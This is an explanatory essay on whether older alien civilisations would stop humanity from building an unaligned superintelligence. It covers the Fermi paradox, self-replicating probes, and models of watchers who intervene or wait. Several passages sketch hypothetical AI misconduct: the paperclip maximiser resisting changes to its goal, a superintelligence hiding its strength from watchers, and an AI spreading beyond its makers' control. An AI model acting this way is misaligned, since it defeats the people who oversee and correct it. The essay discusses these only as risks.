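# Would advanced civilisations stop humanity from building an unaligned AI, and why might they wait?

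## The question and the argument in outline

Many researchers worry that humans will build an artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves, with goals nobody chose for it. Discussion of that danger is usually limited to Earth, but a machine able to travel between the stars would also matter to anyone else living in this part of the universe. A civilisation millions of years older than ours might be able to intervene. Whether it would is a question for both AI safety and the search for life beyond Earth. Nobody has evidence that any such civilisation exists, so the reasoning throughout is about what one would do if it did.

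The argument that they would step in runs like this:

1. At least one older civilisation exists and is near enough to Earth, in person or through its machines, to watch it and act on it.
2. Humans could build a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task) that is unaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended, and this AI could spread beyond Earth.
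3. Its spread would harm something the older civilisation values, such as its own safety, its territory or other living worlds.
4. The older civilisation is able to stop it.
5. So it will.

An older civilisation that could stop the AI would not necessarily do so. It would have to notice in time and agree on a policy, and stopping the AI would have to be better for it than living with the result. The argument also depends on all four premises being true. If each has even odds, given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 6%, without accounting for whether the civilisation would be willing to act. Nobody has good numbers for any of the premises, so these odds are only an illustration, but they show how confident we would have to be in each premise to accept the conclusion.

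Companies on Earth are openly trying to build superintelligence, and as far as anyone can tell, no outside civilisation has interfered. Anyone who accepts the premises has to explain why. The usual explanation is that the danger is not yet close. A civilisation that can cross interstellar space has little to fear from software running in data centres that humans build, power and can still switch off, and it may see no reason to act until a machine appears that could escape. If so, the lack of intervention so far is only weak evidence against the argument. But this explanation also makes a waiting civilisation impossible to distinguish from an absent one until it acts.

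### Unaligned AI and the paperclip maximiser

An AI can be unaligned without being hostile. Developers train a modern system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing in its goals line by line, and its goals can still differ from the ones they intended. This mismatch is a nuisance in a weak system, but the argument about aliens concerns a system strong enough to pursue its goals against opposition. The likelihood of such a system is disputed. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024), the nonprofit's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, which puts them at the pessimistic end of the field. Premise 2 requires much less than their forecast, only a real possibility of catastrophe.

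The standard illustration of why such a machine would spread beyond Earth comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which imagines a superintelligence whose only aim is to have as many paperclips as possible. It improves itself because a cleverer machine makes more paperclips, and it resists anyone who tries to change its aim because a machine with a different aim would make fewer. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories, and when it has used up the Earth it carries on into space. It doesn't hate people, but they are in the way and are made of atoms it can use.

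The argument does not depend on the goal being paperclips. The same steps follow if the machine's goal is to prove theorems, or to push a single number in memory as high as possible. Matter and energy help with nearly every project, and a machine with a goal of the form "as much as possible" never has enough. Even a goal that can be finished leaves some reason to acquire more resources, since they make it more certain that the job is done and will stay done. However, a machine whose goal concerned only events in one building, or only the next hour, would have little use for other stars. The reasoning therefore covers a wide range of possible goals, but it does not establish which of them a machine that people actually build would end up with.

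### How an AI could leave Earth

The usual vehicle in this literature is the self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that arrives in a new system, mines an asteroid or a moon, builds copies of itself from the material and sends them on. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, explains why the economics differ so much from those of ordinary spaceflight. The sender pays only for the first probe, because the probes build every later generation from local rock. The expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail.

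A probe does not have to be fast to cross the galaxy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, gives order-of-magnitude estimates for a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collector in space would gather in some hours. Braking at the far end and engine losses would raise the energy needed. At 1% of the speed of light, a probe would cross the disk of the Milky Way, about 100,000 light-years, in roughly ten million years. At 10%, it would take about one million. Nobody has built a self-replicating probe, and these figures describe only what physics seems to permit, not how to build one.

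An older civilisation might object to self-replicating probes because they could multiply out of control. Ellery cites a 1983 calculation by Carl Sagan and William Newman in which unchecked probes go through 150 generations within a few million years, reach about 10^47 in number, consume the galaxy and then begin consuming each other. Ellery thinks the fear is unwarranted, because builders could add error correction to stop the design from drifting and could cap the number of generations. Ivliev likewise expects careful civilisations to treat uncontrolled replication as a major risk and to control their own probes tightly. Both arguments assume that the builders want to limit replication. A paperclip maximiser would want error correction, to keep its copies making paperclips, but it has no obvious reason to limit the number of generations, so neither argument is reassuring about its probes.

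James Miller and Alexey Turchin suggest in their essay *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* that an unaligned AI would spread by radio before it spread by ship. It would transmit a message containing code or building instructions, and any civilisation that followed them would assemble a copy of the AI. According to the discussion under the essay, a signal travelling at the speed of light would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, some 280,000 years before a ship moving at 90% of that speed. The method works only on listeners rash enough to run what they receive. A civilisation that has lasted millions of years is perhaps the least likely to do this, but it might still care about younger neighbours who would.

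### The Fermi paradox

Premise 1, that an older civilisation is nearby, faces the Fermi paradox. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was. Later writers turned his question into an argument, which Mills, Macalady, Frank and colleagues (2024) summarise with two figures in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in around 100 million years, and the galaxy is around 10 billion years old. Any spacefaring species that arose reasonably early has therefore had time to reach Earth many times over, yet we see no trace of one.

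Other civilisations seem likely to have had a reasonable head start. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, puts the average age of rocky planets in the galaxy at about 7 billion years. If technology takes about as long to appear elsewhere as it did here, roughly 4.5 billion years, other technological species should on average be 2.5 billion years ahead of us. Ellery cites a lower estimate, a median age of 1.7 billion years. The difference hardly matters, because either figure is more than ten times the crossing time.

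Mills and colleagues distinguish the paradox from what astronomers call the Great Silence, the failure so far to detect signals or other signs of technology elsewhere in the galaxy. Most searchers are not puzzled by the silence, since they have covered so little of the sky and so few kinds of signal. The absence of visitors is harder to dismiss. Crawford notes that we know nobody ever took over the Earth for their own purposes, because we would not be here if they had.

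The age of the galaxy supports the argument about AI, because a civilisation could plausibly have reached us long ago. But the absence of any trace means that any civilisation that did arrive is hiding or very hard to see. Crawford finds only two explanations that hold up. Either advanced civilisations conceal themselves on purpose (the zoo hypothesis), or there have been very few of them. Premise 1 fits well only with the first, although a single old civilisation with a probe somewhere in the solar system would be enough to satisfy it.

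### Where the argument has appeared

The argument has mostly been made in comment threads. In July 2015 a user called CellBioGuy began a series on astrobiology at LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. The forum's *Astronomy* index still lists the series. Under the opening post, a commenter asked an AI version of Fermi's question. If AI is a serious risk and intelligent life is common, why hasn't another civilisation's runaway AI already turned us all into paperclips? One possible explanation raised in the discussion was that some civilisations have spread without visible engineering and enforce their rules on dissenters. A reply to this contained most of the argument, though it was offered without much enthusiasm. It described the explanation as close to theology, and added that it would imply a low risk from AI, since such rulers would probably not allow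 a potentially dangerous AI anywhere in their territory.

The idea came up again in a LessWrong discussion of Muehlhauser's (2021) essay *Musk's non-missing mood*. Muehlhauser had complained that many machine learning researchers put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 5%, 15% or even 40% and do not seem upset about it. One commenter guessed that if the zoo hypothesis is true, the aliens will probably step in to prevent a rogue AI, and "anytime now", but would not pin any hopes for life in the universe on it.

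The phrase "anytime now" suggests a version of the argument based on timing, which would explain why aliens haven't intervened so far. If hidden aliens care mainly about runaway machines, we had little reason to expect a visit during the Bronze Age or the Cold War. A visit would make sense in the years just before superintelligence.

Miller and Turchin's essay followed in November 2025. Most of it defends a proposal to broadcast a warning to other civilisations, and only three sentences concern intervention. Miller and Turchin think that if aliens are already observing us in secret, it is "unlikely" that they would let humans build a machine able to consume the galaxy. The essay leaves open whether the aliens would prevent it peacefully or by annihilating us. Miller and Turchin give no argument for "unlikely" and treat the point as obvious, much as the commenters of 2015 and 2021 had done.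 Several people finding the same idea natural is weak evidence that it is true, particularly when they share a forum and its assumptions.

Nobody seems to have written a detailed academic treatment of this exact question. Ivliev's survey is fair evidence of the gap, because it was meant to cover every named solution to the Fermi paradox that Ivliev knew of, yet it doesn't list an older civilisation that polices the AI of younger ones. The solutions it does list include civilisations that turn inward, sleep until the universe is colder, or are destroyed by their own AI.

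The case has to come from neighbouring debates instead. The largest is about whether AI explains why we see no other civilisations. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that superintelligence tends to destroy civilisations before they can settle a second planet, so that they typically last less than 200 years. (A "great filter" is any step that very few lineages survive on the way from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads through space.) The LessWrong post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, where UFAI stands for unfriendly AI, argues that an AI that destroys its makers and then spreads should be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. One reader replied that we would see nothing if the AI expanded at the speed of light, because the first sign of it would arrive at the same time as the AI. The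 dispute matters here because premise 2 assumes an AI that spreads. If superintelligences usually destroy their makers and then stay at home, older civilisations have much less to worry about.

Other works contribute smaller pieces of the argument. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an argument by Miller and Felton that a well-meant AI which got out of control might have left traces we could see, so the absence of traces suggests that civilisations have not repeatedly tried and failed to build one. They allow that other civilisations may have considered the project and judged it too difficult or too dangerous to attempt. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that an outside AI might leave humans alone because an AI they developed independently could contain algorithms worth having. None of these authors set out to ask whether another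 civilisation would stop humanity from building an unaligned AI.

### Four views

The disagreement is between four positions. Some hold that older civilisations would stop a dangerous AI because its spread would threaten them or something they care about. Others think they would stop it only when it is about to exist or has just come into being. A third view is that they would let it happen, or even welcome it. A fourth is that nobody is close enough to act, so humans will have to deal with whatever they build themselves.

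## The case that older civilisations would stop a dangerous AI

The idea that a civilisation might stop a dangerous machine goes back to an argument about space probes in the early 1980s. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that if other civilisations able to build self-replicating probes existed, the probes should already be everywhere. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that no prudent civilisation would build them. Their answer contains much of the case for intervention, but applying it to AI means extending it from self-restraint to stopping others, and from machines that copy themselves to machines that can think.

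### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

Tipler's 1980 paper *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* centres on a "universal constructor". Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out von Neumann probes?* quotes his description of it as a machine that can make any device, including a copy of itself, from raw materials and a program. He estimated that probes carrying such a machine would cover the galaxy within about 300 million years. He thought the cost was modest, and in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), a set of letters in *Physics Today*, he told his critics that a slow first probe would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion, mostly for fuel. Since we see no probe here, he concluded that nobody ever sent one.

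The argument is hard to refute because it requires only one civilisation to send probes. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) connects it to what the writer David Brin called non-exclusiveness, the idea that alien species will not all behave alike, so any reason for staying at home has to apply to every one of them. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, rejects all explanations based on alien sociology for the same reason.

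Sagan and Newman called Tipler's position solipsist because it makes humans the galaxy's only technological species. In 1983 they argued that his probes, which they calculated would consume the galaxy if unchecked, would endanger their makers and everyone else they met. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they concluded that building such machines would be suicidal, and that any civilisation able to build them would realise this and hold back. On this account, caution explains why we see no probes in the solar system.

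The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had already made a similar point in his letter to *Physics Today*. He thought a society able to plan a thousand-year research programme would also stop its machines from consuming the galaxy, and would keep any it launched within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years).

All of this concerns a civilisation's own machines. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, interprets Sagan and Newman the same way and calls theirs the "voluntary refrainment" argument. According to other summaries, their 1983 paper also argues that civilisations would try to destroy any replicating probe they detected. Even on that reading, they would be acting against machines already released, a much smaller intervention than visiting another species' planet to stop its engineers.

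Sagan and Newman's explanation of the silence works better if cautious civilisations police the others. If they only restrain themselves, Brin's principle is a stronger objection, since one reckless species could fill the galaxy unless somebody catches it in time. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' article imagined a cautious civilisation that builds hunters to find self-replicating probes and their makers, and wipe out both. The reader had never been very confident in the idea and had become less so, because Earth seemed to be heading for destruction without any help.

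### From replicators to AI

Critics of Sagan and Newman make a good case that simple probes are unlikely to run out of control. Tipler had conceded that probes might mutate but, like Ellery, trusted engineers to prevent it. Wiley compares copying probes to cell division. Filling the galaxy would take about 10^11 copies, roughly one per star, while a human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. If engineers did no better than evolution, the risk of a runaway anywhere in the galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

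Ellery also points out that to run out of control, a probe would have to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs. Engineers could withhold these abilities by storing its software in a form it can't alter. (*The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), a journal editorial, does concede that several layers of protection still need exploring.)

Neither reply helps much with an unaligned AI, because it would copy its wrong goals accurately. The abilities Ellery would withhold are also roughly the ones that make a superintelligence worth building.

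Another of Wiley's arguments comes closer to the case of AI. He accuses people who fear runaway probes of "biological bias", because they picture a dim machine. He thinks an advanced civilisation's probe would probably be cleverer than any human and would notice if its offspring were harmful. He asks whether we can imagine a group of "brilliant and wise humans" consuming the galaxy by accident, and argues that if we can't, we should not expect it of probes either. This assumes that the probes would be wise as well as brilliant. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is brilliant and would quickly notice abnormal offspring, but it would count as abnormal the ones that had stopped pursuing paperclips. Wiley considers a malevolent maker, a careless maker of simple machines, and an advanced maker of brilliant and benevolent ones. He leaves out the well-meaning maker of a brilliant machine with the wrong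 goals, which is the case that worries AI researchers.

So the old fear is more reasonable for AI than it was for probes. An older civilisation also has more reason to act early against a superintelligence. A swarm of simple replicators is conspicuous because it grows wherever it finds rock, and it has no tactics. A superintelligence could guess that somebody might be watching, stay small until it could defend itself, and plan for an attack.

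The case for destroying a dangerous AI is weaker than the case for destroying Sagan and Newman's probes, because an AI could bargain. Nobody can negotiate with a mindless replicator, so destroying it is the only remedy. But an AI could offer to stay within agreed borders, and if the older civilisation could enforce the agreement, it might lose less by accepting than by fighting.

### Self-defence, resources and other living worlds

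An older civilisation might act to protect itself, because an AI that turned nearby stars into factories would be a military rival with no interest in its neighbours' survival. But the argument also assumes that the older civilisation is far ahead, and the further ahead it is, the less it has to fear. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, considers a probe arriving in an occupied system. The probe has to brake from 1% of the speed of light, which takes a lot of energy over a long period and so reveals its approach. It then arrives short of fuel, and the occupants could quarantine or neutralise it. A civilisation that can defend itself this way might not bother to police Earth.

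Self-defence is a strong motive only if technology has a ceiling. Suppose physics limits what anyone can build, and a superintelligence would get close to that limit within centuries. Then a civilisation with a million-year head start would have more territory and machines than the AI but no better weapons, and an AI that controlled a few hundred stars could do real damage. Nobody knows whether such a ceiling exists. If it doesn't, the threat is small, but the AI would also be very easy to stop, so even a small threat might be reason enough to stop it.

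A civilisation with nothing to fear could still object to losing raw materials. Benford gave this as one reason for restraint, since using up the galaxy's industrial materials would doom later life to a low level of development. Ordinary exploration would not use them up, because in Barlow's scheme building a factory and 10,000 new probes takes at most a handful of minor planets and comets in each system. But a machine trying to collect as much material as possible would seek out the great clouds in which stars form, which Barlow calls "major military prizes". Each cloud holds around 10^30 kilograms of loosely bound gas and dust, while an ordinary planetary system offers perhaps 10^23 kilograms of material that probes could use.

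This motive doesn't single out unaligned AI, because humans in full control of aligned AI might want the same clouds. A civilisation guarding raw materials would police expansion, and might not care much whose goals drove it.

The remaining motive is concern for others, but the most developed account of it suggests that this concern could also lead a civilisation to destroy us. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, distinguish selfish civilisations, which value only their own lives and welfare, from universalist ones, which value these things wherever they occur. A universalist civilisation that valued civilisations for their own sake would want ours to survive, other things being equal. But it might conclude from our rapid, destructive expansion on Earth that we would do to other civilisations what we have done to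 other species. It would prefer that we change, but if it doubted that we could, it might destroy us pre-emptively to protect everyone else.

Baum and colleagues think such a strike "particularly likely in the early phases of our expansion", because a civilisation may become harder to destroy as it spreads. They add that others may only now be able to notice us, since greenhouse gases are changing the spectrum of Earth's atmosphere. They do not estimate how likely any of this is. As a precedent, they mention people who argue that there should be fewer humans, or none, for the sake of ecosystems. This example shows that such values are possible, but not how common they are.

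There is some reason to expect older civilisations to care about others. Civilisations that grow as fast as they can may tend to collapse, so the ones that last should mostly be those that learned to look after their surroundings, whether for their own benefit or for the surroundings' sake. An exception would be a civilisation that expands exactly as fast as it can sustain, which would last just as long and take whatever it could use.

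The danger in this scenario is human expansion. Baum and colleagues list unfriendly AI among the things that incompetent aliens might accidentally inflict on us, but we could also accidentally inflict it on them. The case for stopping such an AI is, if anything, stronger than the case they made about human expansion. A machine that would dismantle every living world in its path is a clearer threat than spacefaring humans, and there is less hope that it would change its behaviour. The reasoning about timing also applies, since the AI would be easiest to destroy before it spread.

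### A power that tolerates life but not rivals

The philosopher Magnus Vinding gives the fullest description of a civilisation that might police younger ones. He proposed it as an alternative to the "grabby aliens" of the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues. Grabby civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they take, and prevent new life from arising there. Vinding's quiet expansionists spread just as widely but leave no obvious marks. They let life arise and develop civilisations, and intervene only to prevent a young civilisation from becoming able to rival them in technology and power.

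If such a power controls our region, it could already be in the solar system, and it may have dealt with many civilisations at our stage. Vinding suggests several reasons why it might keep quiet. Using few resources and staying spread out might reduce its risk of internal drift and conflict. It might want to study young civilisations without disturbing them, or to hide from others whose intentions it doesn't know. Quiet expansion might also be a stable arrangement among great powers, somewhat as states don't seize international waters because they expect a coalition to resist. He also allows for motives that humans would not think of.

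The model has no specific rule about AI, but its rule against rivals would cover a superintelligence able to spread between the stars. Building one is the most obvious way for a species like ours to become a rival, and perhaps the fastest. As with raw materials, the rule forbids rivals of every kind, so it would also apply to a superintelligence that does exactly what humans want.

Vinding assumes the policing rather than deriving it from anything more basic, but there is some reason to accept it. If a power has held this part of the galaxy for a hundred million years while life kept arising inside it, then either no earlier species came close to rivalling it, or it dealt with those that did. A tolerant power with no way of handling rivals would probably have lost its position by now. So if such a power exists, we should expect it to be experienced at intervening. Whether one exists is much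 less certain, and Vinding offers the model as a conjecture that people dismiss too quickly, not as the most likely account.

### What if somebody disagrees?

One objection to any theory in which aliens share a policy is that a single dissenting faction or uncooperative civilisation would break that policy. Vinding gives three reasons why a faction might not. An advanced civilisation may be very good at keeping itself stable, a potential rebel may find the reasons for staying quiet as compelling as everyone else does, and a much larger group can chase a small one that leaves.

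The chase is the least convincing part. Wiley explains why while discussing a different problem, mutant probes that prey on healthy ones. Hunters that start behind a front moving outward at top speed can never overtake it, so rebels who set out from the frontier would get away. Those who started deep inside settled territory would be caught, because the majority's machines would already be ahead of them.

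Vinding points out that the model doesn't require every civilisation to be quiet. Quiet civilisations might be numerous enough to restrain the loud ones, though he grants that the loud ones would win if the numbers were different. Or the first civilisation to expand in a region might happen to be quiet, and could impose its rule on all latecomers, perhaps across a billion light-years. One reader objected that quiet civilisations would lose the race to expand, because collecting most of a star's energy is visible and doing without it might slow them down. Vinding replied that building giant collectors could slow expansion just as much, and that advanced civilisations might all travel close to the physical speed limit anyway.

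The objection that older civilisations might not act as one is a stronger argument against their staying hidden than against their stopping a dangerous AI. Hiding works only if every party complies, whereas a single party can stop an AI. A faction that opposed intervention could not prevent it just by staying out, and would have to protect the AI from its own side.

Barlow's argument doesn't require civilisations to agree with one another. He supposes that a civilisation sends out probes at 1% of the speed of light, in hops of up to 100 light-years, and that each new colony spends 1,000 years building a factory before it sends out more. A 100-light-year hop takes 10,000 years, so the frontier advances that distance every 11,000 years and crosses the galaxy in around ten million. If the civilisation lasts longer than that and no other arises in the meantime, it achieves what Barlow calls "galactic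 hegemony". It would know of all civilisations that arose later and could control their growth.

If civilisations arise more often, their territories meet. Let T be the average number of years between one new civilisation in the galaxy and the next, and L the number of years a civilisation or its probes stay active. Barlow calculates that a typical place lies within reach of at least one civilisation when L^3 is greater than about 10^14 × T. If a new civilisation arose every million years, for example, each civilisation or its probes would have to stay active for about five million years. He sees three ways they might then interact. If they moved freely through each other's space, we would expect to find many probes here, but we find none. If they fought without limit, they would probably have mined the solar system and used up the star-forming clouds. The remaining possibility is that they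 agree on borders. In that case, as under hegemony, Earth lies in the territory of just one civilisation.

Barlow was defending the idea that aliens watch us in secret, not writing about AI, but the point applies well to AI too. Whoever controls this region can decide alone whether to stop an AI. The decision might not be quick, though. In Barlow's scheme, a probe that finds a planet with complex life reports home and waits for instructions. If home is 10,000 light-years away, the reply would arrive 20,000 years after the report was sent, and any AI would be long gone. A controller that wanted to stop AIs would have to give its local machines standing orders and the power to carry them out, which would mean trusting its own AI with the job over millions of years.

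### Leaving the job to another

Suppose instead that several old civilisations are within reach of Earth. All of them would suffer if the AI spread, and any one of them could stop it. Each would prefer that another did. Game theorists know this problem well as the volunteer's dilemma, but writers on extraterrestrial life have hardly discussed it.

In the simplest version there are n civilisations, all alike and unable to consult each other. The AI's spread would cost each of them B, and stopping it would cost the volunteer c, which is smaller than B. Each waits with probability q. They settle where acting and waiting are equally attractive, which means that c must equal B multiplied by the probability that all the others wait:

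c = B × q^(n−1)

The probability that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/B)^(n/(n−1)). If stopping the AI would harm a civilisation a tenth as much as letting it spread, two civilisations both fail to act 1% of the time. Ten all fail to act about 8% of the time, and the figure approaches 10% as the number grows. Adding civilisations therefore raises the chance of failure, but never above c/B. If stopping the AI would do a millionth as much harm as letting it spread, the chance that everyone leaves it to the others is at most one in a million.

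So the free-rider problem is serious only if c, the burden of intervening, is large. A civilisation that is millions of years ahead and already here should need little of its energy and machinery to intervene. But if it keeps quiet because it fears others, stopping an AI could reveal its location and capabilities, and that risk could make c large. Some of the reasons Vinding gives for hiding are therefore also reasons for leaving the AI to another civilisation.

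Real civilisations would also differ from one another. The one nearest the AI would suffer first and could act soonest. The others would know this, so responsibility might fall on it without any discussion. Relying on others would be risky too. Baum and colleagues note that a single exchange of messages over 50 light-years takes a century, so a civilisation that waited to hear whether its neighbour had dealt with the AI might find out too late.

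The opposite mistake is also possible. If the civilisations disagree about whether a particular AI is dangerous, the most alarmed one can decide to intervene without the others' permission, so having many watchers would make intervention more likely. If a single civilisation is in control, no other can do the job for it or overrule it, so the outcome depends on what it wants.

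## The case that they would wait until the danger is close

A civilisation that controls this region and wants to keep dangerous AI out of it has had plenty of time to do so. Earth's air has carried the chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. A watcher (an older civilisation, or its machines, close enough to observe Earth and act on it) could have intervened long before humans evolved. Vinding points out in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* that if the watchers' overriding goal were to keep us from becoming a threat, they would presumably have neutralised us long ago. Anyone who expects them to intervene at the last moment has to explain what they gain by waiting.

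### Most young civilisations may never get that far

A watcher that intervened early would waste effort on civilisations that were never going to build an unaligned AI. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Turchin (2018) counts more than ten catastrophes that could strike humanity within a century, including nuclear war, biological weapons and runaway warming. A civilisation could also survive but lose the ability to build such an AI, for example by using up its resources and giving up advanced technology. If most civilisations meet one of these two fates, a watcher that waits avoids most of the interventions it would otherwise have to make.

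Suppose that a fraction p of young civilisations would go on to build a dangerous AI. Let e be what it costs the watcher to prevent one early, and l what it costs to stop one late, including the risk of failing. Early prevention costs e for every young civilisation, while waiting costs l only for those that get there. Waiting is therefore cheaper if

p × l < e

If one civilisation in a thousand comes close to building an unaligned AI, waiting saves resources on average unless late action (l) takes more than a thousand times as much as early action (e). The ratio could be that large, because l includes some chance of losing the galaxy, while e might be no more than the effort of nudging an asteroid. Gentler kinds of prevention take more effort because they have to be repeated, since a species knocked back to farming could have computers again within ten thousand years or so. Saving resources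 is therefore a good reason to wait only if the watcher is confident of winning late, or is unwilling to exterminate.

Turchin doubts that any ordinary catastrophe would destroy every civilisation, since some would be lucky and others might unite before they discovered nuclear weapons. This is a problem for self-destruction as an explanation of the Fermi paradox, but a watching civilisation can tolerate a few survivors as long as it is there to deal with them.

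The remoteness of a danger is, by itself, a weaker reason to wait than it seems. We would not worry about a threat due in a million years, but William Lane suggests in *Self-Preservation and Information* that a sufficiently long-lived society might treat it much as we treat one due in a century.

### What an undisturbed civilisation can teach

If aliens are here, Vinding thinks their most likely motive is to learn how life on Earth develops, including what it does next. He calls this the "info gain hypothesis", though he doesn't necessarily consider it more likely than all other motives combined. The information is valuable partly because it may be scarce. If only a few civilisations ever arise within reach, each one provides a large share of the evidence about how civilisations turn out.

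Waiting could also be useful. A civilisation that keeps expanding will eventually meet other expanding civilisations, and it would like to know beforehand whether they are likely to fight or cooperate. It could simulate them, but Vinding argues that the simulations would be much more accurate if they drew on real histories, including those of species and cultures that never built a civilisation but might have.

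Contact would spoil this evidence. Zoologists and social scientists try not to disturb the groups they study for the same reason. Once we knew about the watchers, our history would partly record how people behave when they know they are being watched. Vinding gives about a 75% chance that aliens who were here for information would not be clearly visible, and leaves the rest for possibilities such as open experiments. He warns that all his numbers are rough estimates.

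Lane reaches a similar conclusion from more general premises. Like the paperclip maximiser, a civilisation will want to survive and gather resources whatever its ultimate goals are. Moving matter between stars takes more resources than recycling it at home, but information can be compressed and sent with few resources, so an advanced civilisation would want information, rather than matter, from other inhabited planets. It would also want to protect itself from them. These two aims conflict in Earth's case, because killing us would remove both the threat and the source of information.

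Lane thinks artificial general intelligence makes the threat worse by speeding up a society's technological development. A civilisation 100 light-years away that picked up our signals from the 2020s would not know how we had changed in the century since. That delay gives distant civilisations a reason to strike early. A watcher inside the solar system sees us with hardly any delay, so it can wait longer.

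A civilisation that waits would still have to act at some point, and Vinding's *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures* gives the clearest account of when. He imagines that Earth's future rulers send AI-driven probes to study life around other stars. The probes are most interested in civilisations close to their own level, because these are about to become rivals and the probes will eventually have to stop them. Such civilisations are also changing quickly, and this late stage of development is the best guide to what fully developed civilisations elsewhere are like. Vinding then asks why Earth could not be one of the planets under study.

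Both the rivalry in this story and the motive of self-defence require a ceiling on technology. Vinding thinks there may well be one, and estimates that at current rates humans could reach the limit of information processing within about 250 years. The older civilisation should therefore study the newcomer with growing interest until it might have to halt the newcomer's development permanently. Watching would be most valuable and most dangerous just before that point. Lane thinks no civilisation could ever be certain that it had reached the limit, which would give the older one more reason to be nervous.

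The information motive is a good reason to stop a nuclear war, but it may not be a reason to stop an unaligned AI. Vinding suggests that watchers who wanted information would occasionally prevent human self-destruction, because a civilisation that survives teaches them more about future expansionists than one that dies out. However, an unaligned AI that replaced us would itself be an expansionist, and perhaps the closest thing on Earth to what the watchers expect to meet elsewhere. They might want to let us build it and see what it does, for as long as they could do so safely.

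### Leaving humans a chance to solve it

In *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?* (1986), Allen Tough suggests that extraterrestrials might monitor a promising civilisation unobtrusively until it could look after itself, acting only to prevent an imminent catastrophe. He compares this to a parent who grabs a toddler about to run into a busy street and explains later. His main example is nuclear war, which extraterrestrials might prevent by jamming the launch signals or defusing the missiles in flight. He thinks they would interfere harmfully only if we posed a definite and immediate threat to an advanced species.

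For AI, this means giving us time. Humans might work out how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, or might agree not to build one, and in either case the watcher would not need to intervene. Destroying us early would rule out both outcomes. However, the watcher would have to be able to tell a real solution from an apparent one, and care about the difference. A civilisation that forbids rivals of every kind, like Vinding's quiet expansionists, would gain nothing from our success.

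Tough's evidence about alien attitudes is thin. Besides reading the literature, he held two "mock meetings" at home, playing all the extraterrestrials himself, and two more with about 50 students in total. The participants disagreed a good deal, and one thought young civilisations should develop freely even if they made a fatal mistake. The meetings are a fair guide to which policies humans can imagine and defend, but not to which ones aliens would adopt.

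### Hiding from those who might run

A watcher might have purely strategic reasons to stay hidden. Stuart Armstrong's post *Hidden universal expansion* considers a civilisation spreading towards us at a good fraction of the speed of light. The light from its engineering projects travels faster than its ships, so we would normally see it coming. We couldn't resist, but with a hundred years' warning we might rush to build AI, collect most of the Sun's energy and launch escape ships. The civilisation might never catch those ships, and over billions of years those who fled could develop weapons to use against it.

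The expanding civilisation would therefore benefit from hiding until it had surrounded everyone who might flee. It might delay its most visible projects by years or decades, so that its ships arrived before the evidence did. Armstrong uses "runaways" to mean civilisations that flee, not AIs that have escaped their makers, though an escaped AI would presumably be better at fleeing than we would.

Critics in the discussion asked why such a civilisation would hide when it could fire self-replicating machines at every planet in advance. One reply was that the next civilisation might see the destruction and take warning, and that a fast, discreet attack may take considerable resources. The explanation also covers only the period between the arrival of the civilisation's light and the arrival of its ships. If the expansion moves at speed v, the share of the volume its light has reached but its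 ships have not is 1 − (v/c)^3, where c is the speed of light. That is about 27% at 90% of the speed of light and 3% at 99%, so a fast civilisation leaves few places where hiding for this reason would matter.

A watcher already in the solar system has us surrounded, so it no longer needs to hide from us to stop us from fleeing, but it might still want to hide from third parties. A commenter noted that if a civilisation that has been sending out signals suddenly goes quiet, other listeners could infer that something has happened there, so the watcher might let it keep transmitting as camouflage. This is one of the few purely selfish reasons to leave us undisturbed, but it applies only if somebody else is listening.

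Secrecy might also restrain the AI. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* argues that silent civilisations keep an unaligned AI uncertain about who is out there, which could discourage it from expanding recklessly. But an AI that suspects hidden watchers could equally well prepare for them.

### Hanson's sibling civilisation

Robin Hanson's essay *UFOs* (2021) gives the most detailed story about a patient watcher. Hanson wanted to know whether aliens could be behind UFO reports in any sensible account of the world. Such an account would have to explain why advanced aliens are here when the rest of the universe looks dead, and why they stay silent and elusive but still let us notice them.

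He suggests how aliens could be near us and almost nowhere else. In his account, life arose on a planet he calls Eden by a very rare accident, perhaps one that happens once per million galaxies. Billions of years later a rock struck Eden and knocked loose another, which drifted for millions of years and carried simple life into the cloud where the Sun was forming. Thousands of new stars were packed together there, and rocks flying between them spread life to many of their planets. The stars then drifted apart. One of these sibling planets produced a civilisation millions of years before Earth did, and its people went looking for the others.

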